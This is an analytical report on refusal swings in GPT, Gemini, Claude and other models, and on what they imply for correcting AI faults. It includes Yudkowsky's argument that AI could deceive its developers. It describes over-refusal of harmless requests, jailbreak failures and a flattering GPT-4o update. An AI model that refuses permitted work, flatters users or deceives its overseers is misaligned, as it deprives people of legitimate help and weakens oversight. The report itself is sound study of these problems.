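The table below lists the individual cases alongside the findings from the series. "Stricter" means more refusals or less forbidden content, and "looser" means the opposite. "Failures" are replies with forbidden content in OpenAI's tests, and "violations" are Google's equivalent, so the sizes are not all in the same unit. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for the label or, where the label is "unexplained", how strong the evidence is that the change happened at all.

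| Date | Model and content | Direction | Size | Layer | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2023 | GPT-4, sensitive questions | Stricter | Answered 21% → 5% | Unknown | Unexplained | Strong |
| Jun 2023 | GPT-4, opinion polls | Stricter | Answered 97.6% → 22.1% | Unknown | Unexplained | Strong |
| Jan 2024 | GPT-4, riskiest prompts | Looser | Refused 42% → 26% | Unknown | Unexplained | Weak |
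| Feb 2024 | Gemini, harmless image requests | Stricter | Unpublished | Unknown | Side effect | Medium |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini, images of people | Stricter | Refused all | Product setting | Deliberate | Strong |
| Aug 2024 | Gemini, images of people | Looser | No longer refused all | Product setting | Deliberate | Strong |
| Mar 2025 | ChatGPT, images of public figures | Looser | Unpublished | Several | Deliberate | Strong |
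| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, forbidden content | Looser | Violations +8.7 points (text), +12.9 (images) | Probably weights | Mixed | Medium |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5, flat refusals | Looser | No clean figure | Weights | Deliberate | Medium |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-4.1, Israel's global image | Stricter | Refused 20% → 60% | Unknown | Unexplained | Weak |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, abortion | Stricter | GPT-5 refused 0% → 20% | Unknown | Unexplained | Medium |
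| 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, contentious speech | Stricter | Score over 90% → 78% | Unknown | Unexplained | Weak |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial prompts | Looser | Direction only | Unknown | Unexplained | Medium |
| 2025 | Qwen Omni, adversarial prompts | Stricter | Direction only | Unknown | Unexplained | Weak |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, distress | Stricter | Failures 72.7% → 7.4% | Weights | Deliberate | Strong |
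| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, sexual content | Stricter | Failures 21.5% → 9.0% | Weights | Unexplained | Medium |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, harassment | Looser | Failures 18.5% → 25.3% | Weights | Side effect | Strong |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, borderline requests | Stricter | Wrong refusals +3.7 points | Probably weights | Unexplained | Medium |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, illicit help, hate and harassment | Looser | Jailbreak failures 2.4% → 12.2% | Weights | Side effect | Strong |
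| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, sexualized text | Looser | Unpublished | Weights | Side effect | Medium |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash, borderline requests | Looser | Wrong refusals −10.4 points | Probably weights | Unexplained | Medium |
| By early 2026 | Claude Opus on the web, rating an ethnonationalist claim | Looser | Refused 100% → 0%, one prompt | Probably outside the weights | Unexplained | Weak |
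| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, borderline requests | Looser | Wrong refusals −14.4 points | Probably weights | Unexplained | Medium |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, sexual content | Looser | Failures 6.0% → 14.3% | Weights | Unexplained | Medium |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, sexual content | Looser | Failures 14.3% → 19.4% | Weights | Side effect | Strong |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update, sexual content | Stricter | Failures 16.4% → 1.1% | Weights | Unexplained | Strong |
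| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, harmless biology | Stricter | Refused 33.3% → 76.6% | Unknown | Unexplained | Strong |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content | Looser | Failures 3.0% → 8.6% | Weights | Side effect | Strong |

The table leaves out adult mode, the faulty GPT-4o update and the 2025 bug with minors' accounts because none of them is an established change in refusals. It also leaves out the drop in blocked hate images in ChatGPT Images 2.5 because that drop apparently came from milder images.

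### Counting by number, size and direction

| Label | Changes | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side effect | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 16 | 6 | 10 |

Six rows are side effects and five are deliberate changes, but these counts depend on how the rows are divided. GPT-5.2 Instant has two of the six side-effect rows. Merging them makes five of each, while giving each of the model's four subjects its own row makes eight side effects and five deliberate changes. If Google's removal and return of images of people count as one decision, there are four deliberate changes. If only the rows with strong evidence are counted, there are four of each.

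Policy decisions have caused larger swings than training side effects. Google's block stopped every image of a person, and OpenAI went from trying to prevent all images of public figures to allowing most of them. The update on distress cut failures by 65 points, although that figure is probably too high. The side effects with published figures are all under ten points, even though OpenAI measured them on prompts chosen to be difficult.

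That makes sense, because a company can switch off a whole feature in an afternoon, while an accidental change that large would probably stop a release. But this also calls for caution, because if companies catch the worst accidents before launch, the public record contains only the milder ones.

The unexplained changes could change how the two causes rank by size. The share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell by more than 75 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of harmless biology prompts rose by 43 points. The only change larger than these, in Claude on the web, was measured with a single prompt in the study by Scarso and colleagues.

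Five of the six side effects made models looser, but this probably reflects what OpenAI measures and doesn't show that training accidents usually make models more permissive. All five come from OpenAI, and a model that has become too cautious looks like an improvement on its scores. The stricter handling of sexual content in October 2025 may be an accident of that kind.

### What the tally misses

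The label a change gets depends heavily on who found it. Outside researchers found ten of the sixteen unexplained changes, while every change with a known cause was documented by a developer. Three of the outsiders' findings and none of the side effects involve Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that its training has fewer accidents. An announcement is public from the start, whereas a side effect is counted only if someone measures it and publishes the result.

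Companies also have a reason to describe some accidents as progress. Weidener and colleagues note that developers now compete openly on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. An accidental drop in refusals can therefore pass as a planned improvement, at least until someone tests the model with harmful prompts.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out decisions whose effect on refusals nobody has measured. OpenAI gave teenagers a stricter version of ChatGPT, put a biology monitor on its image generator and required approval for some cybersecurity work. Each has presumably changed refusals for someone. Including these three would raise the number of deliberate changes from five to eight, more than the number of side effects.

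Filters can hide side effects completely. A user would see the same refusals whether a new model would have refused all the prompts that a classifier blocks or none of them. The table might not include the loosening behind the filter on GPT-5.2 Instant if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

Finally, once models almost never refuse the prompts in an old test, as Jordan found with XSTest, researchers have to switch to harder prompts and can't compare the new refusal rates with the old ones. The table therefore compares neighbouring releases on one test. This method can miss a slow drift, in which each change is too small to count but the total over several releases is large.

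### How far the unexplained changes could move the answer

Sixteen of the 28 changes in the table, or 57%, have no established cause. Depending on how many of the sixteen were side effects, side effects could account for 21% to 79% of all the changes. Deliberate decisions could account for 18% to 75%. If each of the sixteen had one of these two causes, side effects would outnumber decisions overall if at least eight of the sixteen were side effects.

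One cause is more likely for some of the swings. GPT-5.3 Instant's extra sexual content was probably an accident, because OpenAI said the model didn't support adult content and the next release had the same fault. The sharp correction in May 2026 and GPT-4's greater resistance to jailbreaks in 2023 were probably deliberate. The improvements in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seem to come from better general training, rather than from a decision about particular content or an accident. The two largest well-measured changes, GPT-4's refusal to answer polls and Claude's refusal of harmless biology, could still be either deliberate or accidental.

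Among the changes in the table with a known cause, the largest were deliberate. At OpenAI, whose detailed scores make accidents easiest to find, side effects outnumber deliberate changes by five to three. The table doesn't support the broader claim that refusals mostly follow written policy, or that they mostly drift by accident.

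## What each cause implies about whether mistakes can be corrected

The cause of a refusal swing also matters to a larger dispute about whether AI developers can safely learn from their mistakes. Some researchers think that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody able to correct it. OpenAI and others reply that releasing models gradually lets developers find and fix faults while they are still small. Refusals are a useful test because outsiders can watch developers try to fix the same kind of fault over many releases.

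### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the pessimistic argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if misaligned. They can experiment on weaker systems first, but he expects some problems to appear only in the stronger system and others to "recur after being suppressed by a first patch".

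One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Developers could try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks that would help only if they predicted all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the future into the period before AI is strong enough to kill everyone, when people survive their failures, and the period after. Developers have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment has to last into the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town, where the townspeople can still beat him up. His good behaviour there is weak evidence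 of what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky's most recent full statement, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), includes an example closer to refusals. NASA built its Mars lander Viking 1 to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

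### The case for gradual release

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already argued for a "tight feedback loop" of learning while the stakes are relatively low.

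Joanne Jang applied the same idea to refusals in her post on the image rules of March 2025. She expected OpenAI's policies to change again and wrote that updating them on real-world feedback "isn't failure; that's the point of iterative deployment".

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction, a company should wait until it knows how to avoid that. MIRI objected that OpenAI instead treats its uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn on the way. Fortune (2025) reported a narrower complaint from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He thought OpenAI's post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

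The two sides agree on more than these exchanges suggest. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Yudkowsky also accepts that earlier lessons help. He thinks NASA's Mars Observer, a probe lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, might have failed even sooner without the experience of earlier missions, though that experience wasn't enough to save it.

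Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there will be a critical try, but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Joe Carlsmith (2024) similarly writes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that people sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. So the disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from one system will still hold for a much more powerful one.

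### What refusals can test

When a chatbot starts writing erotica or refusing biology homework, the company can withdraw it, so the change isn't a critical try. The chatbot presumably isn't trying to hide the change either, so refusals provide almost no evidence about whether AIs would work against attempts to study their motives, which Carlsmith considers a particularly important part of the worry.

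Corrections to current models do bear on what happens before the first superhuman AI. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among the questions the book leaves open. Consecutive versions of ChatGPT are fairly similar. If OpenAI removes a fault from one version, we can see whether it returns in the next.

This is an easy test, so failing it is more informative than passing it. If developers can't keep a fault out of a model released three months later, they have little reason to expect alignment to survive a much bigger change. Success barely weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they expect many things to work in the first period. They point out that Newton's mechanics predicted a huge range of cases very well but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

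That may sound like a way to make the theory immune to evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against the book in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. But the case for gradual release can become just as hard to test. If a fix that lasts counts as success and a fault that returns counts as useful feedback, no refusal swing could be evidence against it. Jang's remark doesn't go that far, since it concerns rules that OpenAI chooses to update, not faults that return unintentionally. To make the case testable, its supporters need to say how quickly developers should find faults and how often the same fault may return.

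### If most swings are decisions

If most large changes in refusals result from policy decisions, the optimistic inference is that developers can move a model's behaviour where they want it, so the changes don't show that control is failing. A company that dislikes the result can also reverse the decision.

This holds only if the decision changes the model's behavior, as OpenAI's October 2025 update on mental distress did. The next two Instant models scored about as high as the updated GPT-5 Instant, so the improvement seems to have lasted, though the models may have been scored on different versions of the test. The image rules of March 2025 are a weaker example, because ChatGPT still refused many of the violent or hateful images that the new rules allowed.

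The optimistic inference also leaves out why companies change their rules. Competition and politics may have contributed to OpenAI's looser image rules, and the company shelved its plan to allow erotica only after advisers, employees and investors objected.

Outside pressure can be useful. It probably kept OpenAI from launching its erotica feature with an unreliable age check. But it can also undo a correction. A company that controls its model perfectly may still remove a safeguard because a competitor has dropped its own. Brundage made a similar complaint when he asked how much proof of danger a company will demand before it holds back. Someone worried about a first critical try would want the company to make the right decision as well as have a model that carries it out.

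### If most swings are side effects

If training accidents cause most swings, every new model could bring back a fault the developer had fixed. Because OpenAI starts its ChatGPT updates from a base model, a new version doesn't inherit the corrected weights of the old one. The correction carries over only if it is part of the new training data, the rewards or the tests a model must pass before release, and even then a new reward can outweigh it.

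However, among the six side effects in the tally of 28 swings, there is only one good example of new training reopening a fault, and a few possible ones. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more forbidden sexual content than the repaired model it replaced. GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of its predecessor's gain in resisting jailbreaks, which could be a reopening if that gain came from a deliberate fix. The sexual content from GPT-5.5 Instant may have continued a fault that OpenAI had filtered in earlier models but not removed. Gemini's excessive caution in 2024 appeared in a feature that was only weeks old, so Google had no earlier repair to lose.

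Developers can also correct a side effect quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant, it already had a filter in ChatGPT for the model's sexualized text. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days, after users complained about its extravagant compliments. However, the filter corrected only ChatGPT, not the model itself, and the withdrawal solved the problem for users without giving OpenAI a new model free of the fault.

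Correcting only the product is sometimes at least as good as correcting the model. Retraining a model doesn't change a separate filter, so the same filter can outlast several models. In its safety post, OpenAI recommends stacking safeguards so that a failure has to get past all of them. However, a company must still be able to operate its safeguards and replace its models. Engineers lost that kind of access to Viking 1, but no change in refusals in the tally stopped a company from restoring an older version.

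A repair to the model can also be shallower than its test scores suggest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune's Goldman (2025) that a developer who trains a model not to flatter people may instead teach it only to avoid obvious flattery. Adler later asked whether ChatGPT was fixed after the GPT-4o withdrawal, and whether a test for sycophancy would have caught the problem. He was discussing flattery, but a model trained to decline forbidden requests might similarly learn to decline only the kinds of prompts that its developer tests. Testing the repaired model on prompts not used in the repair would help rule this out.

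Mixed cases fall between these. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google chose the direction of the change but couldn't control its size. A developer with many releases ahead can measure the overshoot and adjust the next model, but with a critical try there would be no next model. A long series of mixed cases would therefore give Yudkowsky's argument some support even if every one ended well, because it would show developers relying on repeated attempts.

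### How far one more swing should change our minds

We can use invented numbers to estimate how much one more refusal swing should change our belief that corrections persist, meaning that new training rarely undoes an earlier repair. Suppose we start out 50% confident that they do, and the next release can bring at most one swing in an area the developer has already corrected.

We assume that a decision causes such a swing in 20% of releases whether or not corrections persist, because people make decisions for other reasons. A training side effect causes one in 10% of releases if corrections persist and in 30% if they don't. Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

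new belief = *P* × *a* / [*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*]

Here *P* is the starting belief that corrections persist, *a* is the chance of what we observed if they do, and *b* is the chance of the same observation if they don't. For a side effect, the updated belief is 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 25%.

| What the next release brings | Chance if corrections persist | Chance if they don't | Belief afterwards |
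|---|---|---|---|
| Swing, caused by a decision | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Swing, caused by a side effect | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Swing, cause unknown | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| No swing | 70% | 50% | 58.3% |

If a change in refusals comes from a policy decision, it doesn't affect confidence that repairs will persist. This is partly because "persist" here means only that a repair survives further training, so a company deliberately reversing its own repair doesn't count as a failure. A change that is a side effect of training cuts that confidence in half. If the cause is unknown, confidence falls by less than half, because the change could be either a decision or a side effect.

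The row for an unknown cause matters most in practice, since more than half the swings in the tally have no established cause. Its figure of 37.5% holds only if a missing explanation is uninformative, and it may not be. If companies explain their decisions more often than their side effects, a missing explanation should make us somewhat more pessimistic about whether corrections persist. Suppose they explain 80% of their decisions but only 40% of their side effects. The chance of an unexplained swing is then 10% if corrections persist (4% from decisions and 6% from side effects) and 22% if they don't (4% and 18%). The belief that corrections persist falls to about 31% instead of 37.5%.

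These results depend heavily on the assumed difference between 10% and 30%. If side effects occurred in 20% of releases when corrections persist, seeing one would lower the belief only to 40%. Nobody knows the true rates, and one clear case of a reopened fault is not enough to estimate them well.

It is also easy to count the same fault twice. Under the original assumptions, a second side effect would lower the belief from 25% to 10%, but that calculation treats the two side effects as independent. If the excess sexual content in GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant came from the same training data, it is one accident that appeared in two models. And if OpenAI hadn't repaired the first model, the second is not evidence about whether repairs last.

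### Five measures of a correction

Since a known cause leaves so much open, we also need a way to judge corrections one at a time. Five measures cover most of what matters:

- time to detection, from the release until the developer notices the fault;
- time to correction, with separate figures for when users stop getting the wrong behaviour and when the model itself stops producing it;
- the layer where the developer made the fix, such as a filter, a product setting or the weights;
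- the cost in the opposite error, such as the harmless requests a model now refuses because its developer made it stricter;
- survival, or how much of the fix remains in the next release.

Survival needs three failure rates from the same test. Let *f*₀ be the rate before the fix, *f*₁ the rate after it, and *f*₂ the rate in the next release. The share of the fix that remains is

(*f*₀ − *f*₂) / (*f*₀ − *f*₁)

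The result is 1 if the next release is as good as the repaired model and 0 if it is as bad as the faulty one. This assumes that without the fix, the next release would have failed as often as the faulty model, which is only a guess.

Improving the two times can worsen the other measures. A developer can fix almost any mistake in an afternoon by blocking the whole subject, which would score very well on speed but very badly on the opposite error, refusing acceptable requests. Publishing only the speed of a fix omits the result that might reflect badly on the developer.

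### Two corrections compared

Google chose to block images of people in Gemini, while the sexual content from GPT-5.5 Instant was a side effect of training. Google may not consider its block a mistake, since it imposed the block to stop a worse problem, but the block also kept users from generating harmless pictures.

| Measure | Gemini's block on people | Sexual content from GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
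| Time to detection | None, since Google chose the block | None, since OpenAI reported it at release |
| Time to correction | 188 days for paying users, about a year for free users | Model updated within the same month |
| Layer of the fix | Product setting, after work on the generator | Weights, apparently |
| Cost in the opposite error | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Survival | Access later widened to free users | 88% in June, 51% in GPT-5.6 Sol |

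Reversing this decision took far longer than correcting the accident in the weights, even though Google could have switched the feature back on at any time. Google waited because it wanted a better generator first, and building one took months of technical work. How quickly a company can reverse a decision depends on how quickly it can deal with the reason for it.

OpenAI's repair looks fast partly because it isn't timed from March 2026, when GPT-5.3 Instant showed a similar fault. If both models had the same fault, OpenAI took about two months to fix it and relied on a filter to protect ChatGPT users in the meantime.

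Google's correction of its policy decision lasted better than OpenAI's correction of a training side effect, but the evidence for it is thinner. Google's restored feature reached more users over the following months, which suggests the company was satisfied with it, but there are no figures for how often it still refused. OpenAI's record is much more detailed. Its failure rate was 16.4% before the May update, 1.1% after it, 3.0% in June and 8.6% in GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half of the improvement was gone within three months.

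GPT-5.6 Luna, released on the same day as Sol, kept 90% of the improvement. OpenAI knew about the fault when it released both models, so knowing about it wasn't enough to keep it out of Sol. The difference must have come from how OpenAI built the two models, but the company hasn't explained it.

Both corrections are hard to judge because figures for the opposite error, refusing permitted requests, are missing. Google's new generator might have refused many harmless requests for pictures of people that its rules allowed, and OpenAI's updated model might have refused many requests for love scenes in ordinary novels. OpenAI could settle this for its model by running the faulty and repaired versions on a fixed set of permitted fiction requests and publishing how often each refused.
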